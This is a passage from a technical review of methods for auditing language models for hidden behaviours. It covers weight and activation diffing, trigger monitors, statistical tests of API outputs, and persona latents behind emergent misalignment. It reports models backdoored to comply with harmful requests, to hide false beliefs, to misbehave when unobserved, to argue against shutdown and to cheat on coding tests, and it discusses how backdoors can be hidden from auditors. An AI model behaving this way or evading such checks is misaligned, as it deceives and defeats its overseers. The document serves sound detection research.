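Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on a larger model with more hidden content. Other researchers had trained Llama 3.3 70B to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes with chocolate, and then to conceal these beliefs. The list of raised tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, all subjects of the false beliefs. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

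Some of these matches are much weaker than others. "Tech" and "math" could appear in the list for almost any fine-tuned model, and with 52 beliefs to choose from, a few matches are likely by chance. A control trained on similar documents without the false beliefs would show how many. The results also depended on the reference text. Colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, which matches the false belief that reward models prefer colour words in Spanish answers. If a hidden behaviour depends on context, an auditor may need reference text close to that context.

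### Monitoring inputs with the weight change

*Watch the Weights* introduced the directions that Petrowitsch and colleagues turned into words, but used them to monitor a model while it runs. The method takes the 20 largest directions from each of the same two matrices at every layer. During ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any input that produces a similarity outside a direction's range, then widens that range to include it.

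This design limits false alarms. If new inputs come from the same mixture as earlier ones, the nth ordinary input is equally likely to have any rank among the first n, so its chance of setting a new high or low for one direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

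*Watch the Weights* tested nine combinations of trigger and training method on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the trigger. The paper's text gives a detection rate of 93% to 100%, but its results include one model at 67%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had classed them as normal. Detection was much better with rarer words. False alarm rates were below 1% throughout. On five models backdoored through reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of the triggered requests. A competing method that uses only outputs caught between 0.3% and 32%, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

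These error rates are per input. Suppose ten prompts in a million contain the trigger and the false alarm rate is 0.5%. Even if the monitor catches all ten, it also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts. The monitor can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Every model in this test had a backdoor, so the results don't show how a harmless fine-tune would compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier test of model diffing methods on control models trained on the trigger with normal answers.

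### Building a reference model for the suspect

An auditor usually can't train a matched control, because that requires the suspect's training prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a different kind of reference. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without its hidden one. They then run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining difference:

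s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^reference(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x))].

The method can give clues to an unknown trigger because prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also get high scores. For example, one backdoored model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

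Haselhorst and colleagues use a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, which is too low for so many groups. If the scores of harmless groups follow a normal distribution, about 26 of 518 would exceed it by chance. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 3.7. The Harry Potter group still easily exceeds this, but the other group does not.

The test covered 12 suspect models, eight of them with backdoors, and scored each from 0 to 1 by how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking. The backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two released Chinese models, one of which scored 0.22 against 0.16 for random orderings.

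Haselhorst and colleagues also trained four of the backdoored models on near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but get normal answers. These models allow a partial check on whether the method detects only the subject of the training. In the Harry Potter model, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with only 3.7 for near misses. The method therefore responded to much more than the subject, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to rely on the weaker signal from nearby prompts.

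The researchers had no matched control for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts about grading criteria ranked first, but almost all of that model's additional training had involved grading, so a model trained on the same tasks without cheating might have given the same result. The test prompts also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

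Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find an arbitrary password from ordinary prompts, because no other text is close to it in meaning. They also do not report how often the method would flag a harmless model as suspicious. When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, its backdoor became unreliable, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

### Teaching the suspect a behaviour it may already have

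Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the suspect itself on blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect it of hiding. They allow training to change only a small, random share of the LoRA parameters, usually 3% to 25%. If the model already behaves this way in some hidden context, it should need less change to do so everywhere. To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn, they calculate

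R = (behaviour score after training a share p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them).

If the suspect model scores 72 out of 100 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them, its R is 72/80, or 0.9. A control that scores 20 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them has an R of 0.25.

The main experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one left out obvious dangers and another argued against being shut down. Each had a control trained on the same kind of system prompt paired with good answers. Ten prompting attacks produced the behaviours equally often in the backdoored models and the controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, each backdoored model learned its own behaviour faster than its control did.

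The controls were not a perfect match because they had trained on only half as many examples, but a further test makes it less likely that this difference explains the result. The researchers trained every backdoored model on all five behaviours, and four of the five models almost fully recovered their own behaviour but not the others. The exception was the model backdoored to leave tasks unfinished, a behaviour that all five were slow to learn.

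Kane and colleagues then tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, using examples related but not identical to each behaviour. All seven learned faster than their base, Qwen3-14B. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly, and the base is not a matched control. Training on a subject may make related behaviours easier to learn even when nothing is hidden.

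They also applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The comparison was between behaviours in one model, so part of the gap might arise because any model learns to make false claims about running code more easily than it learns the other two behaviours.

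The share of parameters trained must be large enough for a model to learn something, but not so large that the controls learn the behaviour as well as the suspect model. The best share also varied between behaviours, so an auditor who tried several shares and reported the largest gap would overstate the evidence. Kane and colleagues say they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rates. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour and does not reveal the trigger, so it can test a suspicion but not discover an unknown backdoor.

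### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that a developer who expects an auditor to compare weights, activations or outputs can hide some backdoors from that comparison. There are also mathematical limits on what an auditor can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

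One of their proofs applies to any model, but only if the auditor can't see inside it. Even an auditor who can send inputs to both the original model and the backdoored one would need an infeasible amount of computation to find a single input on which their outputs differ. No method that compares only outputs, including Diff Mining, could therefore find such a backdoor. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, the codes that show who sent a message. Much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

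Another proof shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the model's weights and training data. It covers networks much simpler than transformers and assumes that a certain mathematical problem cannot be solved efficiently. It also assumes that the auditor has only one model and must decide whether it is clean. In model diffing, the auditor may also have the base model's weights and can then see exactly which weights changed. The proofs do not rule out finding a backdoor this way, but the auditor would still have to work out what the changes do.

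## Testing differences in what two models write

An auditor with access only to a model's text output can still compare its answers to the same prompts before and after a change. Because chat models choose their words partly at random, the auditor needs a statistical test to establish that something changed, and further tests to describe the change.

### Whether the outputs differ at all

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one to check whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models serve the weights Meta released. Their test compares answers position by position. Let S(P, P) be the average number of positions at which two of the base model's answers to the same prompt have the same token. S(Q, Q) is the same average for the fine-tuned model, and S(P, Q)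 is the average for one answer from each. The distance between the models is

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 · S(P, Q).

If the models behave identically, answers from different models match as often as answers from the same model, and D is zero apart from sampling error. In the earlier example, the base model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.9, and each answers "no" otherwise. Two base answers match with probability 0.52, two fine-tuned answers with probability 0.82, and one answer from each model with probability 0.58. D is then 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18.

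To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two models many times and counts how often D is at least as large as it was for the original samples. An auditor with unlimited access to the base model can instead compare it with itself by repeatedly drawing both samples from it.

Comparing position by position works with few samples, but it ignores how words combine. Suppose one model writes "hot day" half the time and "cold night" the other half, while the other model splits evenly between "hot night" and "cold day". Each position then has the same word frequencies in both models, so D is zero, although the models never give the same answer. A test that looks for exact matches between whole answers would detect this, but it usually needs many more samples because long answers rarely repeat word for word.

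Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations per passage. The changes they tested included watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%. When they compared each of eight models with itself, the test falsely detected a difference 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

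The test also detected fine-tuning in Llama 3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps on 1,000 examples. This was true even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages.

The test's sensitivity makes a positive result hard to interpret. A model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. When Gao and colleagues changed only this setting, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the change at least 97% of the time. A mismatched chat template could also have produced a positive result. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but the providers' token counts matched the older Llama 3 template, so the researchers used the older one for their own samples. In their audit, 11 of 31 commercial services differed from Meta's weights at both standard levels of precision. The test doesn't show whether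 the cause was quantization, different settings or further training.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Later tests need fewer queries or use more information. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it against answers from a trusted local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method works only for open models, because the auditor has to run the copy. When a service returns probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the first token's probabilities and shuffles the samples to get a p-value. *DiFR* (2025) points out that many ways of generating text can produce statistically indistinguishable answers. If the auditor and the provider share the random seed for sampling, the output is nearly determined, so a change is much less likely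 to go undetected.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, rely on prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. If the logits of the two tokens differ by Δ and the temperature is T, the model picks the likelier one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)),

ignoring all other tokens. Suppose the tokens are tied and fine-tuning raises one logit by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 51.2%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. A prompt with one clear favourite would give the same token before and after the change.

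Chauvin and colleagues find nearly tied prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They tried this on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers and found enough such prompts on most of them. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only output text. It is designed to detect changes from any cause, including graphics processors, compilers and misrouted requests.

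The newest of these tests, *API-TAIL* (2026), estimates the temperature from the answers before testing them, which should keep a different temperature setting from looking like a different model. The paper also cites experiments in which the software running a model changed its outputs even though the weights and settings stayed the same. An auditor who wants to attribute a difference to training would therefore need to run both models on the same system, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial service.

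### Testing one behaviour with a tolerance

An auditor may not care about every difference. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for whether one chosen behaviour has changed by more than an allowed amount. A program scores every answer from 0 to 1 on that behaviour, such as toxicity, and the test compares the two models' scores.

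The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new prompt that the two models' scores will differ in a certain way. A small neural network sets the bets, using only earlier prompts. After each prompt, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the two models' scores, φ is the network's function and ε is the tolerance. If the difference is within the tolerance, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without raising the false alarm rate. If the wealth grows by 5% per prompt, this takes 62 prompts.

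Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during training. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected a change in even the Llama version closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They repeated that check only 24 times per model, so it is rough, but the 5% limit also follows from the mathematics of the test.

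The tolerance serves the same purpose as DESeq2's minimum fold change. But someone has to choose in advance which behaviour to test, so a toxicity test would not have detected ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

### From a difference to a description

Researchers have also tried to find differences that nobody specified beforehand. In 2022 and 2023, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues generated sentences describing how two collections of text differ, and scored each sentence by how well it told the collections apart. VibeCheck, which Lisa Dunlap and colleagues published in 2025, applied a similar idea to language models. It extracts traits, called "vibes", and tests whether they predict which model wrote an answer.

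Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to VibeCheck and similar tools in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. The tools do not explicitly match the prompts that the two models answer, so a difference between the prompts could be mistaken for a difference between the models. The tools also lack rigorous statistical validation, which matters when a change is subtle and a false report is harmful.

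*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to words, rather than their written answers. It looks for kinds of words that one model predicts better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were". It keeps a group of words if the median difference in probability is above 0.1 or the probabilities typically differ by a factor of more than 2.7. A language model then labels each group. The groups are hypotheses to test on new text, because the method finds them and measures the differences on the same text and sets no error rate.

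### Proposing and testing a hypothesis

Pope and colleagues keep these two jobs separate. Their method starts with a bank of prompts, and they used three. Persona has 135 categories, such as agreeableness, with 1,000 statements each, and the researchers ask the model whether it would say each statement. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each Persona category counts as one context. The researchers grouped the BOLD prompts into 50 clusters and the TruthfulQA prompts into 15, by similarity of meaning.

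Both models answer the same prompts with the same settings. The researchers then split the prompts in each context into two parts. GPT-5 reads 20 of each model's answers to prompts in the first part and proposes a difference in no more than about 100 words. It doesn't see the second part, so a pattern that arose by chance in the 40 answers it read should not reappear there.

A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge. It receives the proposed difference and one answer from the second part, but isn't told which model wrote the answer. It then scores how well the answer fits the description of the base model, from 0 to 100. Half the answers come from each model.

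The Mann–Whitney test compares the two sets of scores by counting pairs. Suppose three base answers score 80, 70 and 40, and three answers from the changed model score 60, 30 and 20. The base answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. This share, 8/9 or about 0.89, is the AUC, the chance that a random base answer scores higher than a random answer from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of these give an AUC at least this high. If the labels meant nothing, all 20 would be equally likely, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

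The real tests used 80 to 400 judgements per hypothesis. Pope and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each prompt bank at a false discovery rate of 5%, and called the hypotheses that passed "validated". GPT-5 then sorted the validated hypotheses into themes, but they did not test the themes. The whole process cost about nine cents per hypothesis.

### Recovering personas injected by prompt

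To check the pipeline against a known answer, Pope and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to respond as each of 36 personas, including a moral nihilist, a supporter of gun rights and someone interested in mathematics. They used the unmodified model as the base. For each persona, they looked only at the 35 contexts about other subjects.

In one example, the prompt was a statement that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The base model answered as a neutral AI and cited science, while the changed model cited the Vedas. GPT-5 proposed that the changed model answers "through a Hindu-dharma lens", which matched the injected persona.

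On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with an AUC of 0.94 in the context where GPT-5 had proposed them and 0.88 in other contexts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each hypothesis as matching the persona or not. It classified at least one as a match in every run, and 65% as matches on average.

At least one match is easy to get. If the matching model wrongly accepted 5% of hypotheses, it would find at least one match among 35 about 83% of the time. The average of 65% is much better evidence, though the rate varied widely. Confucianism was recovered in 87% of contexts and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid playing that role. Two of the researchers also labelled 60 of the hypotheses. They agreed with each other on 77%, and Gemini agreed with one of them on 83% and the other on 77%, so the matching is fairly subjective.

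Because these models had the same weights, the test shows that the pipeline can describe a strong change in behaviour, but not that it can find the effects of training. An instruction to play a role affects almost every answer, while fine-tuning may change answers only slightly or occasionally.

### Three changes to real models

Pope and colleagues next compared three pairs of models with different weights. In reasoning distillation, a Llama 3.1 8B model had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In knowledge editing, the researchers altered the weights of Llama 3 8B directly to replace ten facts. In unlearning, Llama 2 7B had been fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They ran the pipeline three times on each pair:

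| Change | Prompt bank | Proposed | Validated (mean ± SD) | AUC, same context | AUC, other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 ± 2.5 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 ± 3.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 ± 1.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 ± 12 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
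| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 ± 3.4 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 ± 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 ± 2.5 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 ± 0.9 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The AUCs are averages over the validated hypotheses only. If the procedure's assumptions hold, about five of the 108 validated hypotheses for reasoning distillation may be false on average.

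The counts of validated hypotheses are not directly comparable between changes, because the researchers used 120 judgements per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. An AUC of 0.60 has a p-value of about 0.029 with 120 judgements and about 0.007 with 200. On BOLD, where about 25 distillation hypotheses passed, the next one would have needed a p-value of 0.026 or lower to pass. So some of the editing hypotheses that passed on BOLD would have failed with only 120 judgements, which may explain why editing has more validated hypotheses there than distillation although their average AUCs are nearly equal. Unlearning had the most judgements and the fewest validated hypotheses, so a lack of data doesn't explain its low counts.

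The same judgements determine whether a hypothesis passes and what its AUC is, so some validated hypotheses have AUCs inflated by chance. Pope and colleagues treat a large drop in AUC from the original context to others as a sign that a difference depends on context. Part of that drop could occur because the original AUC was inflated, especially for knowledge editing on Persona, where fewer than a third of the hypotheses passed.

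AUC varied little between repeated runs. The run accounted for 0.02% of its variance, and the type of change for 36.6%. But each run proposed new hypotheses, so similar AUCs don't show that the runs produced the same descriptions. The number of hypotheses validated for editing on Persona also varied considerably between runs. The runs repeated only the analysis, not the changes to the models, so each kind of change has only one replicate.

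In the editing experiment, one of the ten new facts was that Abel Seyler, an 18th-century theatre director, had died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as dissidents or political prisoners. One hypothesis about this pattern had an AUC of 0.877 in the context where GPT-5 proposed it, but only 0.555 in other contexts. The large change in longer answers barely showed when the researchers measured how strongly the models agreed with Persona statements, using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The average change on that measure was about 0.015.

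When finishing BOLD sentences, the unlearned model left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong more often than the original model. The pipeline detected this side effect of the training, but none of its hypotheses from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter, the subject the model was trained to forget.

### What a validated hypothesis means

A validated hypothesis is a statement that helps a judge tell two models apart on new prompts of the same kind. Pope and colleagues say that validation doesn't make every clause true. GPT-5 tends to combine several contrasts in one hypothesis, and one accurate clause may be enough for the judge to tell the models apart.

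Suppose a hypothesis describes the base model as brief and warm, and the fine-tuned model as long-winded and cold. If only the length differs, the judge can still score most answers correctly, so the hypothesis passes even though its claim about warmth is false. Testing each clause separately would reveal the error but require more tests.

For prompts about narcissism, the full distillation hypothesis had an AUC of 0.900. The researchers' one-sentence summary of it kept the main contrast between step-by-step analysis and blunt answers but had an AUC of 0.746, so the omitted details had evidently been helping the judge.

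Some of those details may come from how the researchers processed the text. They removed the distilled model's reasoning before comparing the answers, but one validated hypothesis mentions a marker left over from that reasoning. A judge could recognise the model by such a marker even if the rest of the hypothesis were wrong, much as a stray marker misled the judge in the Greek study.

Validating a difference doesn't establish its cause. Compared with its base, the distilled model more often identified itself as an AI, supported human oversight and rejected harm. Pope and colleagues suggest it may have picked up these habits from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with human feedback. But the base was a text predictor that tended to wander off topic, so training on almost any set of helpful answers might have had a similar effect. A control model trained on ordinary chat answers would test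 this, but the study had no controls.

The study also never compares a model with itself. Pope and colleagues cite the zero for unlearning on Persona as evidence that the pipeline doesn't invent differences. That result is reassuring, but it isn't a null comparison because the two models did differ. Comparing two identical copies would mainly expose processing errors, while comparing two harmless fine-tunes would show how many true but unimportant hypotheses an auditor should expect.

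The Mann–Whitney test may also overstate the evidence because it treats multiple answers to the same prompt as independent, which is pseudoreplication. The researchers drew 20 to 100 answers per prompt because TruthfulQA has only about 54 prompts per cluster, and they needed enough answers to judge.

### Language models as judges

This design can tolerate a biased judge. If the judge gives long answers higher scores but the two models write answers of equal length, this affects both sets of scores equally. A poor judge mostly adds noise, which pushes the AUC towards 0.5 and hides real differences. This holds only if the judge is not told which model wrote each answer and the answers were not used to form the hypothesis.

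The choice of judge still affects the results. Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. The order of the changes by number of findings was the same with all three judges, from distillation with the most to unlearning with the fewest. But for editing, the average number of hypotheses validated per prompt bank was 29.3 with Qwen, 14.0 with Gemini and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano. For unlearning, Qwen validated ten hypotheses across the three banks, while Gemini validated one and GPT-5 nano two.

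Qwen's findings can still be correct if the other judges are just less sensitive. Qwen had higher AUCs in most of the comparisons where the judges clearly differed. But an auditor who used only Gemini might have concluded that the unlearning had no notable side effects.

The judges also gave different hypotheses the highest scores. For editing on Persona, only about 14 of the 27 hypotheses with the highest AUCs under Qwen were also in the top 27 under Gemini. The top of such a list is therefore a poor guide to which difference is largest.

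The way hypotheses are judged can also cause the pipeline to miss real differences. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 sometimes described a real difference the wrong way round. The judge then separated the models in the opposite direction, giving an AUC below 0.5. These hypotheses were discarded because the test checks only for values above 0.5.

### How the results depend on the prompts

Unlearning produced no validated hypotheses from 135 Persona contexts but ten from 50 BOLD clusters, so an audit with only Persona prompts would have missed its effects. Tests of whether two models' outputs differ overall also depend on the prompts. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits was detectable 11% of the time with English Wikipedia passages and every time with French ones. They had expected testing to be harder with creative tasks than with constrained ones such as coding,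 but found no such pattern, so it is difficult to know in advance which prompts will reveal a change.

To avoid a fixed prompt set, *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples texts that are likely under either model and counts how many are much less likely under the other. This could reveal differences on subjects that no benchmark covers, but it requires the models' probabilities. Every text in the chosen probability range counts equally, so texts with a rare trigger would still make up a tiny share of the sample.

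The difficulty with rare triggers is easy to calculate. If one prompt in 10,000 sets off a hidden behaviour, the chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of the time, the auditor would see nothing unusual. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of triggering the behaviour even once.

A pipeline like that of Pope and colleagues would rarely detect a behaviour that appears in one of every 10,000 answers, even if it were triggered once. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from the changed model in each context, or 2,700 across the Persona bank, and the chance that any of these contains the behaviour is about 24%. If GPT-5 did notice it and proposed an accurate hypothesis, the judge would still have to guess on 9,999 of every 10,000 answers from the changed model, giving an AUC of 0.50005. Detecting that AUC with 80% power would take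 about 800 million judgements by the researchers' formula for planning a study, even without correcting for multiple tests.

A test that counts occurrences would be far more efficient, but the auditor would have to know which behaviour to count. If the base model never shows the behaviour, the auditor would need about 50,000 prompts per model to expect five cases, all from the fine-tuned model. Under the null hypothesis that both models show the behaviour equally often, the probability that all five cases come from the fine-tuned model is 1/32, or about 0.03.

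Controlling the false discovery rate does not prevent these misses, because it limits only the share of reported findings that are false. A method that reports nothing meets that limit. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline looks at typical answers and may miss rare or adversarial failures. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the trigger occurs in the auditor's prompts. A password trigger may not appear in any of them, however many there are.

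An auditor with a good guess about where to look is much more likely to find the behaviour. If one in 20 of the auditor's prompts triggers it, 100 prompts will all miss it only about 0.6% of the time.

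## Internal and behavioural evidence compared

Tests of written answers miss behaviours that the auditor's prompts don't bring out. Comparisons of activations can find some of these, but they also find differences that never affect what a model writes. An auditor who runs both kinds of test on the same two models may find a difference with both, with only one, or with neither.

### What each combination supports

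| Internal change | Behavioural change | What the combination supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | A real change, although the two findings may be unrelated until steering connects them | After training on bad advice, a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o was more active and the model gave malicious answers |
| Seen | Not seen | A behaviour that the prompts didn't bring out, a change that the model doesn't use, or a false positive | With only 5% bad examples in the training data, the same latent rose but the model gave no malicious answers |
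| Not seen | Seen | An internal method that missed the change, or a difference in settings | Chat training changes behaviour profoundly but left no clear trace for the Activation Difference Lens |
| Not seen | Not seen | No change of the kinds that these two tests can detect | Agents mostly failed to identify false facts diluted with web text, although some of the models still accepted them |

When both tests find something, their agreement is weaker evidence if they can make the same mistake. Suppose each test raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless fine-tunes. Both will raise one on only 4% if their errors are independent, but on the full 20% if both simply respond to the topic of the training and so err on the same models.

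If the behaviour seems to have changed but the internals don't, either the internal method was applied to the wrong part of the model or something outside the model changed, as when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt.

### A persona latent in GPT-4o

The first two rows of the table come from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and on insecure code. They then gave each model 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Control models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

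To look for an internal cause, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's original training and used it for every model. They measured each latent's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

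The strongest of the ten latents was the toxic persona latent, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that use role-play. Many of the other nine were related to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

The internal difference, the behaviour and the steering test therefore all support the same conclusion. The effect on the original model is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best ten of 1,000 latents by their effect on the same 44 prompts. The suppression in the fine-tuned models is better evidence, because the researchers selected the latents by steering only the original model.

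The change in the toxic persona latent also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, including the controls. This was partly because the researchers had ranked the latents by how much they increased in nine of the misaligned models. But the controls were trained on the same subjects, so the change didn't just reflect training on topics like health or cars.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring the latent would have given early warning of the misalignment that appeared with more bad data, but this doesn't show that the models trained on 5% bad data were dangerous. Their tendency towards misalignment may have been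 too weak to appear in a test of only 44 prompts, or too weak to affect any answer.

Another of their models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It also scored zero on the 44 prompts and had a more active toxic persona latent. For this model, broader tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight, a behavioural change that the 44 prompts had missed.

All this was easier than a real audit. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour to explain, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by only a brief fine-tune. When they ranked the latents by activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But an auditor would have to recognise them among those 100, and would have no known misbehaviour to measure when steering.

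### Replications and rival explanations

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the harmful ones because those personas made the bad advice easier to predict. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rate of misaligned answers.

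They also searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the idea that the personas come from ordinary human writing.

A latent chosen because it became more active in misaligned models might describe the misalignment without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting a group of persona directions before any fine-tuning. It tests whether these directions are necessary and sufficient for the misalignment, comparing them in each test with an equal number of random directions. The 1,000 latents that Wang and colleagues steered are only a partial control of this kind, because all of them had become more active during fine-tuning.

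*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different personas distinct, which could produce some of the same behaviour as a shift towards one bad persona. To separate the two explanations, the paper suggests repeating the harmful fine-tune while training the model to preserve its original questionnaire answers under a range of personas. If the assistant still became harmful, that would show that a shift can occur without that damage. The paper also recommends tracking internal and behavioural measures together throughout training, with matched harmless controls, to show whether the internal change regularly comes first, as it seemed to in the 5% models.

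### Auditing agents with internal tools

Another way to compare the two kinds of evidence is to test whether an AI agent with internal tools finds more than one that can only talk to the model. Agents with the Activation Difference Lens did much better than chat-only agents, but the changes in those tests were narrow and left strong traces. A harder test used a model trained to hide its motive.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Like the Llama model on which Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining, it had learned 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, in its case from documents about an invented Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The auditor, an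 agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the odd habits, which was that the model had learned to exploit known errors in reward models.

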